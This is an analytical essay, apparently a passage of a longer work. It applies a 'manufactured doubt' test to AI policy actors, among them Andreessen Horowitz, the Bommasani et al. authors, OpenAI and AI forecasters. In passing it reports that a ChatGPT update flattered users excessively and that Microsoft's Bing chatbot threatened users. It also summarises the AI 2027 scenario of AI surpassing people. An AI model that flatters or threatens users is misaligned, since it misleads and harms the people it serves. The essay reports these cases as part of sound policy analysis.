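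Suppressing dissent also does damage that is harder to notice. Elliott warns that scientists who are always on guard against misinformation may stop listening to people outside their field, and that journalists may stop reporting minority views that deserve attention.

### Campaigns that get through

The opposite mistake is to judge a campaign of manufactured doubt to be sincere. This is harder to notice because the company behind it won't complain, as a wrongly accused scientist would. The tobacco companies' research committee lasted 44 years, and the people who took up smoking in that time had no way of knowing that somebody had misjudged it.

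With the same evidence, the regulator can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Suppose she demands stronger proof, and so catches only 50% of the manufactured cases but clears 98% of the sincere ones. Among the same 100 dissenters, she would wrongly accuse about 2 people instead of 9, but she would miss 5 manufactured cases instead of 2.

How sure she should be before acting against the actor depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the doubt is manufactured, *M* the harm of letting a campaign through, and *F* the harm of treating a sincere doubter as a fraud. She should act when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

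If missing a campaign is four times as bad as making a false accusation, she should act when the probability of a campaign is above 20%. If the reverse is true, she should wait until it reaches 80%.

*F* depends on what she plans to do. A slight suspicion is enough reason to ask an independent statistician to repeat a company's analysis, but she should be nearly certain before she bans a scientist from giving evidence.

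### The defence lawyers' complaint

Some lawyers who defend against product lawsuits think the idea of manufactured doubt is a way to avoid answering criticism. Schachtman Law's *Manufacturing Consent* makes this complaint about Michaels and his allies. It says that when a scientist with industry ties criticises a study, they call the criticism corrupt, but when he accepts that a product does harm, they call it a reluctant admission. It also says that they ignore the conflicts of interest of scientists who help people sue, and that they assume the disputed claim is true, because otherwise there would be nothing wrong with doubting it. The essay cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science.

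The writer has taken a side, but readers can assess his argument without trusting him, and some of it is right. Anyone who starts from a company's motives is assuming that the company is wrong, so the form begins with the state of the evidence.

The complaint about reluctant admissions is weaker, because a conclusion that goes against the speaker's interests deserves extra weight. But the same rule applies to an expert who earns a living by testifying for injured workers. A regulator should learn little when such an expert finds harm and a lot when he doesn't. If Michaels wants to discard reviews by scientists with conflicts of interest, he would have to discard these experts' reviews too.

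Merton's norm also applies to reassuring claims, so a company that examines only the studies that threaten it is doing half of what Merton described. The phrase "manufactured doubt" isn't always just an insult. In the tobacco papers, which the essay doesn't discuss, the industry described its own strategy. But where no such papers exist, an accuser who offers only the phrase hasn't answered the criticism.

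### Learning to pass

Once companies know the criteria, they can adapt to each of them:

- **Venues.** A company can have one office approve every statement, or stop its scientists from publishing.
- **Money.** It can fund people who already agree with it, disclose everything, and pay for an occasional unwelcome study on a product it no longer sells.
- **What would settle the question.** It can name a condition that nobody will meet for decades, such as a 30-year study of workers.
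- **Changing with the evidence.** It can concede a point that has stopped mattering and start a new dispute.

This changes what the signs are worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of campaigns and 15% of sincere actors contradict themselves between venues. The likelihood ratio is 4. If campaigns become more careful and only 15% of them contradict themselves, the ratio falls to 1 and the sign is useless. If only 5% do, the ratio is one third, and a contradiction becomes evidence of sincerity, because mostly amateurs still make that mistake.

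Amateurs will also do badly on the form itself. A patients' group without a press office may forget to declare a small grant, or say different things in a leaflet and a letter to a journal. The regulator should ask such a group for an explanation before holding anything against it. The group's opponents may also know the form and flood her with accusations. She should ignore any accusation that comes without a document or a date.

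Some signs are hard to fake. A company may release its raw data, name a fair test with a deadline, and sign a contract to print a warning if the result goes against it, all only to look sincere. Even then, the regulator learns the result, and the public is warned if the company was wrong. She should therefore give more weight to commitments that could hurt the company than to tone or consistency. She can also choose at random which of the company's claims to check in detail, so that it can't prepare only the ones it expects her to read.

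### Matching the response to the verdict

De Melo-Martín and Intemann see little promise in banning dissent, rebutting it or discrediting the dissenters. Elliott adds that having criteria for bad dissent isn't enough to know how to respond to it. Most of the responses below are milder than banning, rebutting or discrediting.

| Verdict | Grounds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | The actor tells the same story everywhere and has named a fair test | Answer the argument, include it in any expert assessment, and help to pay for the test |
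| Undetermined | The range of probabilities is wide, or important facts are missing | Judge the argument on its evidence, ask for data, funding and a condition by a fixed date, and accuse nobody |
| Probably manufactured | The probability is high even on cautious assumptions, but nothing proves intent | Have somebody independent redo the analysis, discount what has to be taken on trust, and publish the dated record with the actor's reply |
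| Manufactured | Internal documents or testimony show intent | Say so and publish the documents, keep the actor off advisory panels, and refer false statements to the courts |

Sincere dissenters who are wrong still deserve an answer, but the regulator should not act on their advice. Even after a company is proven to have run a campaign to manufacture doubt, somebody should check whatever data it has released.

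"Undetermined" will probably be the most common verdict, because internal documents are available in few disputes. A regulator who thinks she has to choose between "honest" and "fraudulent" will tend to choose based on which side she already dislikes. She can avoid this by leaving the verdict open and setting a date to review it.

Policy doesn't have to wait for that date, because whether to restrict a solvent depends on how likely it is to do harm and what the restriction would cost. The company's sincerity matters only for the evidence she has to take on trust. She can see how much it matters by estimating the risk with and without the company's studies.

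Suppose a limit on the solvent is justified if the chance of harm is above 30%. If the regulator estimates that chance at 60% with the company's studies and 85% without them, she should impose the limit either way, and she can leave the question of motive to a court or a historian. If her estimates are 20% and 45%, the decision depends on whether she counts the company's studies. Even then, it would usually be quicker to repeat the most important study than to find out what the company's managers believed.

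The US Department of Energy had an easier task with beryllium, since it was able to lower the exposure limit without proving why the industry kept asking for more research.

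## Testing the argument that AI risk is too uncertain to regulate

The officials who cut the beryllium limit were replacing a rule that even the industry's consultants had admitted was too weak. Lawmakers dealing with frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time) often have no old rule to replace, and many people have told them to wait for better evidence. In 2024 this argument featured in the defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes members of Congress who told Governor Gavin Newsom there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

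### The argument at its strongest

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), published five days before the veto, is the best statement of the argument. Bommasani, Arora and fifteen colleagues expect "significantly more powerful and risky" models in the near future and want a system of early warnings as soon as possible. But they argue that a "highly committal" policy, one with serious consequences if it turns out to be wrong, needs strong evidence about the risk it addresses, and that scientists don't yet have it. Researchers disagree about which risks matter most, when they will arrive and who should deal with them.

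Much of the missing evidence concerns marginal risk, the danger an AI model adds to what people could already do. If a chatbot gives poison-making instructions that anyone could find with a search engine, restricting the chatbot protects nobody. Measuring marginal risk requires comparing people who have the chatbot with people who have only the search engine.

Rules written too early may also target the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order singled out models by the amount of computing used to train them, but Bommasani and colleagues say no solid evidence supported the thresholds. A model just below a threshold could be more dangerous than one above it.

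Early rules could even end up serving the companies they restrain, which economists call regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, who formalised the theory, as saying that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", and names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. AI has all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture doesn't require corruption. If a regulator can't test a model without help, she asks the leading developers how, and their practices become the standard that smaller rivals must meet.

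### What the argument combines

"We don't have enough evidence to regulate" contains claims of fact, forecasts and value judgements, and they don't all deserve the same answer.

Whether AI risk is uncertain depends on which harm the speaker means. In January 2025, an international panel of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reported that AI was already causing harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, child abuse material, unreliable answers, bias and loss of privacy. The panel found only partial evidence about large job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of human control. Because the evidence changes quickly, a regulator has to update this second list before using it, starting with hacking.

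Anyone who says there is no evidence of the harms on the first list is exaggerating doubt. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, calling concern about AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". They also cite several studies that found that language models still associate demographic groups with different traits after training has removed openly hostile statements. Helberg could argue that this bias is too slight to need a law, but he would then be disputing how large the bias is, not whether it exists.

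"No evidence" can mean that no disaster has happened or that nothing points to one. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues say these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings, which were also evidence about the shuttle. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, raised a similar objection around the time of SB 1047, noting that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy were already sceptical that models could ever be catastrophic.

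The argument also relies on forecasts that good evidence will arrive before a catastrophe and that early rules will misfire. People who call forecasts about catastrophe guesswork, as some academic sceptics do, should be equally strict about forecasts of regulatory failure. Regulatory capture has a long history in other industries, so the worry is reasonable, but that history doesn't establish how likely a particular reporting rule is to stifle a particular industry. If an actor demands measurements of the danger but offers only an opinion about the harm regulation would do, the regulator should record this as a double standard.

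Lawmakers still have to judge which mistake would be worse. A mistaken rule costs developers money and delays useful products. If lawmakers fail to pass a rule that is needed, most of the harm falls on people who don't own shares in AI companies. Two honest people could agree on every fact and forecast and still disagree about whether to regulate.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept part of the argument. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce reporting rules at once, because reports reduce the uncertainty.

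They list 15 such measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025. The US and the UK each had one, a government institute that studies AI.

The threshold from the previous section, *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), applies here too, with *F* now the cost of a needless rule and *M* the harm that a needed rule would prevent. With invented figures:

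| Rule | Cost if the danger is unreal | Harm prevented if it is real | Justified above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a type of model | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Duty to report tests and incidents | 0.5 | 5 | 9% |

A regulator who puts the probability of danger at 15% should require the reports but not impose the ban. The sceptics' best reply is to dispute the estimate of 0.5 for the cost of reporting. If that cost were 2, the threshold for requiring reports would rise to 29%, and she should do neither.

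Casper and colleagues call the cost of some extra paperwork "practically negligible" and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to assess risks and release models in stages. That shows the rules would cost those three companies little, but it doesn't show the same for smaller developers, whom the capture argument is about. Limiting the duties to very expensive models would spare most of them. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing and cost on other grounds. They agree that both can be poor measures of danger, but say that nothing else may be workable until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well.

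The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models might improve transparency. The groups differ mainly on whether lawmakers should act now or study the issue further.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the "black box"

The argument can be respectable even if some people who use it are not, so the regulator has to judge each user of the argument separately. She can start with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, because it made a claim she can check.

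AI safety advocates often call models "black boxes". A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of calculations that use billions of other numbers, called weights. A training process, not a programmer, set the weights by adjusting them until the output improved. Anyone who has a copy can read every weight, but that doesn't tell them why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out.

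In a 2023 letter to President Biden, and later in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the firm said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign to stop the development of superhuman AI, quotes the passage and says that researchers who study the insides of models at the leading companies rejected it outright.

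The campaigners have a stake too, but later statements by developers support their claims. SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". It also cites a *New York Times* article on researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere still struggling to map even small parts of models. SignalFire is an investor and had no obvious reason to overstate the problem.

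The claim was therefore false when the firm made it, and it was still false in mid-2026. The regulator would fill in the rest of her form like this:

| Question | Evidence found | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim go beyond what specialists accept? | Yes. It declared an open problem solved | The writer may have confused being able to read a model's code with understanding its answers |
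| Do its statements differ between venues? | The same sentence went to both governments. A statement to a technical audience: not found | |
| Does money explain it? | The firm invests in AI, and the claim removed an argument for restricting open models | The firm was open about who it was, and may believe in open models anyway |
| Did it say what would settle the question? | Not found. The passage doesn't identify the "advancements" | Letters to politicians seldom carry references |
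| Did its claims change with the evidence? | Two people involved reportedly conceded the error. A correction sent to either government: not found | Nobody may have felt responsible for the text |

The concessions came from John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter to Biden, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm. Carmack reportedly said he hadn't proofread the letter, which makes carelessness more likely, at least for him. But somebody wrote the sentence, and somebody at the firm sent it to a second government.

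Andreessen Horowitz exaggerated how certain it was that a problem had gone away, unlike tobacco companies, which exaggerated uncertainty about a danger. A legislator who believed either claim would reach much the same conclusion, that there was no need to act yet. Other parts of the firm's evidence were reasonable. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* argues that open models let academics do research without commercial restrictions, and outsiders can indeed study the insides of a model only if they have its weights.

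Casado's firm had treated a research question as settled without citing any research, but he later set a much higher standard for other people. In a December 2024 post that Casper and colleagues quote, he argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", and complained that the discussion still relied on "research questions and hypotheticals".

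The firm's intent is "undetermined". The false claim and the double standard both count against the firm, but without drafts or emails the regulator can't tell whether it lied or failed to check the claim. She can disregard the claim either way, and she should ask for a reference the next time the firm tells her that something has been solved.

### Seventeen authors and their companies

Bommasani and colleagues listed only universities and research institutes beside their names. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect:

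- Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta.
- Fei-Fei Li had co-founded World Labs.
- Percy Liang had co-founded Together AI.
- Ion Stoica had co-founded Databricks and Anyscale.
- Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded :probabl.

In October 2024 the group added a note disclosing that "several authors" had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave their personal views. It didn't name the authors or the companies. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which overstates it a little, since anybody could look up who ran AI research at Meta. But a busy legislator wouldn't have looked, and the group was asking legislators to raise the standard of proof for rules on some authors' own companies.

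Omitting industry ties is a stronger sign of manufactured doubt than having them. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. If every academic who manufactures doubt has such a tie, and 88% of sincere ones do too, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 88, or about 1.14, so finding a tie barely changes the odds that an academic is manufacturing doubt. Tobacco money was a useful sign because most scientists who wrote about passive smoking didn't have any.

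The article shows little sign of exaggerated doubt. It calls scientific understanding "quite limited", which was true, and treats severe harm as a real possibility. It also proposes a "blueprint" that would say in advance which evidence should trigger which response, for example what a government should do if a model shows a certain ability. The 1954 tobacco pledge contained nothing like this. The article's main weakness, which many sincere calls for research share, is that it leaves the blueprint blank, with no triggers, deadline or estimate of the harm waiting would do. Casper and colleagues call its milestones "unworkably vague" and say that existing work already reasonably meets them. The list of risks it calls for, for instance, is hard to distinguish from a repository published before the article.

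I found no direct reply to the charge about conflicts of interest. The closest thing to one is the expanded version that appeared in a scientific journal in July 2025, with three more authors and a statement of interests. The statement listed company ties for Li, Stoica and Liang, and for four other original authors whom Casper and colleagues hadn't counted, although some of those jobs may have begun after the first version.

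The argument had also changed. The new version warned that people had used calls for evidence to justify inaction on tobacco and fossil fuels, and cited Casper and colleagues' paper. It asked governments to require AI companies to publish more about their safety practices and to protect outside researchers who test models without permission. Such rules would burden Meta and its competitors, so authors with a stake in such companies had recommended something against their own interests.

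Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of groups like this one are manufacturing doubt. The regulator doubles the odds for the missing disclosures and cuts them to a quarter for the recommendations, which leaves a probability of about 5% that this group is doing so. She hasn't compared what each author says elsewhere, and the group still hasn't named a test, so a fair entry on the form is "undetermined, and probably sincere". She should ask each author for a full list of interests and ask the group to fill in one line of its blueprint by a fixed date.

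### OpenAI's risk reports and its lobbying

Unlike an investor or a group of academics, a frontier developer can give the regulator a technical account of its own product's dangers. Developers publish "system cards", which describe what a model can do and what the company found in testing, and sometimes reports on what went wrong. The regulator can compare these with what the company was asking of lawmakers at about the same time.

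OpenAI (2024) submitted evidence to the same House of Lords inquiry as Andreessen Horowitz, offering to share its experience of building AI and of "studying and advancing AI safety". Its record for 2025 includes these pairs:

| 2025 | What OpenAI reported | What it told politicians |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | The system card for its deep research tool said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats | In a proposal to the White House, it asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from burdensome state laws |
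| May | It explained how it had released a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, although some expert testers had felt that something was off | Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| July and August | It treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution, while saying it lacked definitive evidence | It asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal safety agreement |

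The columns are in tension but don't contradict each other, because the right-hand column makes no claim about biological risk. The White House proposal based its argument on competition with China and the burden of differing state laws. Somebody can believe both that a model is dangerous and that fifty separate state laws are a bad way to control it. The regulator would want to know whether OpenAI's lobbyists mentioned the biology results when they met officials, but that entry is "not found".

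OpenAI does better than most at saying what would change its mind. Its published Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. In July the company applied stricter safeguards to a model before it had proof that the model had reached the level that requires them, so it acted under uncertainty when its own product was at stake. The commitment is weaker than a contract because OpenAI can rewrite the policy. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

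Altman's change of position on licensing is the most suspicious evidence in this case. In May 2023 he recommended that the US create an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he opposed prior approval, although his company's own reports described more dangerous capabilities than before. If he had been following the evidence about risk, his support for licensing should have grown. He may have had other reasons, such as stronger Chinese competitors or a closer look at how approval would work, and a regulator could ask him why he changed his position.

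The people who run a company can also spend their own money on politics. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz were among the founders of a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". This is evidence of what Brockman wants from Congress, but not evidence that OpenAI's system cards are misleading.

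The 2025 record contains little manufactured doubt, because OpenAI wasn't telling lawmakers that the dangers were doubtful. It is still unclear whether the company was candid with them. The finding about 2025 doesn't extend to 2026. OpenAI published more system cards and incident reports that year, but no matching month-by-month comparison with its 2026 lobbying was found.

### Companies that disagree

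AI companies haven't taken one position, so it is usually a mistake to write that "the industry says the risk is too uncertain". When California debated SB 1047, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, said that the state should probably pass it. A year later Anthropic endorsed a narrower California transparency bill. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025, but Meta refused.

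AI companies and investors also argue from different grounds. Birhane and colleagues quote a 2024 statement in which Meta complained that European rules would stop its models from learning to "accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics on social media". That complaint is about the drawbacks of regulation and doesn't address the dangers of the models. Amodei has admitted that developers don't understand their own models, while Andreessen Horowitz has announced that this problem was solved. These claims can't both be right, and Amodei's company and Andreessen Horowitz both make money from AI.

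Companies' interests explain some of this. A company that gives away its model's weights has more to fear from a rule about what users do with them than a company that keeps them on its own servers. A large developer with a safety department may find a safety law easier to obey than a new rival would, and critics suspect some companies of exaggerating the danger for that reason. The regulator should keep a dated record of each company's positions, because several have already changed.

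### A study of 27 patterns of influence

Three files are too few to show which arguments AI companies use most often. Birhane and colleagues, a team led from Trinity College Dublin, tried to find out from a much larger number of cases. They listed 27 "mechanisms" by which companies influence regulation, in five categories. The mechanisms include lobbying, officials moving between government and industry, ignoring or misreading existing laws, playing down risks, and relying on studies that lack rigour.

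They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the summits in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The team sampled these 75 from the 181 articles left after filtering 24,629 search results by source, title words and relevance.

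They counted 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 articles. They also found narratives justifying the influence in 49 articles and sorted the narratives into 11 groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is unnecessary red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest, such as winning an "AI race", and then competitiveness (12).

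None of the 11 arguments is that the science is unsettled. The closest is that regulators should wait until the technology matures, and it was rare. This matters for anyone who expects AI companies to copy the tobacco industry, because defenders of the companies in this sample mostly argued about what rules would cost and seldom about whether the harm was real.

The study has serious limits as a measurement. Two team members read each of the 100 articles separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. For 35 articles, their choices had nothing in common. They settled the differences by discussion, which doesn't show that another team would reach the same answers. The readers also had strong views, since the paper calls corporate capture an emergency, and they could see the companies' names.

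The results also depended heavily on which articles the team chose. The team found lobbying in 40% of the forum articles but 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials changing sides in 24% of the forum articles but 5% of the Reuters ones. People who share articles about corporate influence pick the ones that contain it. Reuters reports have the opposite weakness, because private lobbying seldom makes the news. A quiet campaign to persuade officials that the evidence is thin could have gone on throughout without appearing in either set of articles.

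Birhane and colleagues describe their study as interpretive, say that it doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and name the foundations that fund their laboratory. The study is good evidence that reporters often heard certain arguments, but it can't show that the people making them were insincere. Some of the mechanisms it lists, such as lobbying, are legal activities that charities also use.

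### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three quotations come from recent arguments about AI and which come from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. A cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 said that current evidence didn't support a precaution. The physicist Fred Singer, writing about the climate in 1990, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

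The resemblance is real but proves little, because sincere doubters say the same things. The three cases differ in how much people knew at the time. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 1990 the IPCC was only just reaching its first conclusion that the world was warming. The members of Congress were writing about events that hadn't happened. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging people by quotations taken out of context.

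Manufacturing doubt requires a finding to dispute. In 1954, tobacco companies disputed the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable body of results, so a company that calls a forecast of disaster uncertain is right, and may still be right after another ten years of research. The comparison with tobacco works better for narrower findings, such as bias in language models or the opacity of their reasoning, where someone can deny what specialists have established.

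Early research on the ozone layer is a closer match for the larger AI risks. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Oreskes and Conway, who describe scientists predicting damage before anyone had detected it, which helped people know where to look. Those scientists wanted to prevent damage they couldn't yet prove was coming, and researchers who warn about future AI models are in roughly the same position.

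Another difference, according to Hiscott, is that some leading figures in AI talk openly about the risks of their own products. Cigarette makers in the 1950s did not publish reports on how dangerous their next brands might be. But the openness in AI has limits, and here the older cases are useful. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes threatened users. It fixed the problems, but according to Casper and colleagues it never published a report on their causes. They also quote a legal website that warns companies about engineers who mention a design risk in an email, because an opposing lawyer may use it. British American Tobacco's lawyers gave similar advice about research, and an AI company that follows such advice can truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger.

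S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign before he broke with the company, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because such a demand can end a delay if it specifies what proof is needed, by what date, and what will follow.

In a young field like AI, the regulator can therefore look at how an actor treats the collection of evidence. Somebody who sincerely thinks the evidence is too thin should want more of it and support incident reports, outside testing or some other way of getting it. Bommasani and colleagues support such measures. Casado's post, as quoted, would have governments keep to existing rules until they understand the risks, but the regulator would record "not found" for how he thinks they should get the data. An opponent of reporting rules may have good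 reasons, such as trade secrets, lawsuits or the cost to a company with ten employees. The regulator should then ask what alternative the opponent would accept that would produce the same information, and write down the answer.

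## Testing independent researchers who disagree about AI risk

The regulator should also fill in the form for people who are probably sincere, because a form that made everyone look guilty would be useless. Researchers who disagree about AI risk are a good choice because their views differ widely, they argue in public, and several have put dates on their predictions.

### Opponents who wrote a joint statement

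In April 2025 two groups published opposite accounts of where AI is heading. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The AI Futures Project, whose members include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over programming and then far surpass people, all during 2027.

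That November the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen think somebody will more likely than not build it within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if anybody builds and deploys it in that time, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

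That is a proper answer to the question of what would change their minds, but it can't be checked until the mid-2030s. Their prediction that people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years is even less useful to a regulator. In the nearer term, both groups thought AI systems might beat expert humans on all the leading tests by 2027 or 2028, but Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that such scores would not show that AI can do the jobs the tests imitate. They gave their reason for discounting the tests before the results came in, whereas the tobacco companies asked for laboratory evidence and dismissed it when it arrived. A critic can still complain that Narayanan and Kapoor have made few predictions that could soon be proved wrong.

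The two groups looked for an earlier test. Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 where participants tried to find near-term predictions they strongly disagreed about, but to their surprise found none. For example, neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They say they are now working together on measures that would distinguish their two predicted futures sooner.

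The researchers also want the same evidence. In their joint statement, they ask for independent audits, reports on safety measures, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Someone raising doubts to delay regulation would have little reason to ask for these.

Both groups have something to lose by being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have named their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, after their thesis and are turning it into a book for 2027. The AI Futures Project has built its reputation on expecting rapid progress. I found no information on who funds either group's work, but both let opponents question them. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* links to three debates between members of the two groups and disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses one by one.

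### Grading a forecast

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project marked its own predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these results:

| What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
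| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top US companies were 0 to 2 months apart |

Overall, they estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace they expected. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives a higher figure, 75%, but seven of those are about computing power, so they averaged by category and led with the lower figure.

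They also admitted to an error in a graph of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, as estimated by the research organisation METR. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as their forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph showed. A sceptic should prefer 0.66, because it compares progress with the graph readers saw.

The researchers were more generous in grading their own non-numerical predictions, most of which they judged to be on pace. One was that companies would update their models "frequently", but a reader objected that the researchers had never said how often that was. Someone who disagreed with them would have been a better judge of these predictions.

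Their forecasts have moved in both directions. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI (the year by which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving) was 2028, and Lifland and Larsen both had medians of 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they report that their timelines have become slightly shorter again.

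All three medians were therefore later than the year in the title. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The gap wasn't secret either, as a critic might allege, because Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another of the scenario's authors, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Still, someone who saw only the title would have got too early a date.

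They have also said they will watch next whether progress matches the scenario. In that scenario, by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five at programming tasks that take a person about three working weeks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026 managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. That length would have to double more than five times in under eight months to reach three weeks.

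Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, made a prediction with a deadline on the other side of the disagreement. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him saying that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks by the end of 2025. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on the tasks earlier, looking ahead to 2027. No final score was found, but anybody with the list of tasks could work it out. His prediction concerns what AI can do, so even a clear win would be little evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

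The same collection shows that some enthusiasts made bad predictions. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human within a year, a prediction the compilers marked "mostly false". A software developer offered to bet a six-figure sum that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not.

### LeCun and Bengio

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the methods behind today's AI. LeCun thinks people exaggerate the dangers, and Bengio is among the best-known scientists warning of them. A regulator therefore can't decide who is right by comparing their qualifications.

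*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) presents LeCun's reasoning as a chain of premises taken from an interview he gave on the Lex Fridman podcast while he worked at Meta. He concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. One of his premises is that everyone's AI assistant will block persuasive attacks by other AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Another is that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting advantage.

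The second of these fits the AI Futures Project's own grading, since the leading US companies were closer together than the scenario predicted. This support is useful because it comes from people who disagree with him, but it is only partial, because a race among a few companies is very different from AI that defends everybody.

LeCun's view suited his employer, Meta, which gave away its models' weights and opposed SB 1047. He has since left, so the regulator has a rare chance to compare what he says now with what he said there. If he makes the same argument now that Meta doesn't pay him, his salary probably wasn't the reason for it. If he began to warn of catastrophe soon after leaving, with no new evidence, she would have to wonder what he had been keeping to himself. I found no statement from him about catastrophic risk since his departure. She should leave that entry blank rather than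 guess from his earlier interviews.

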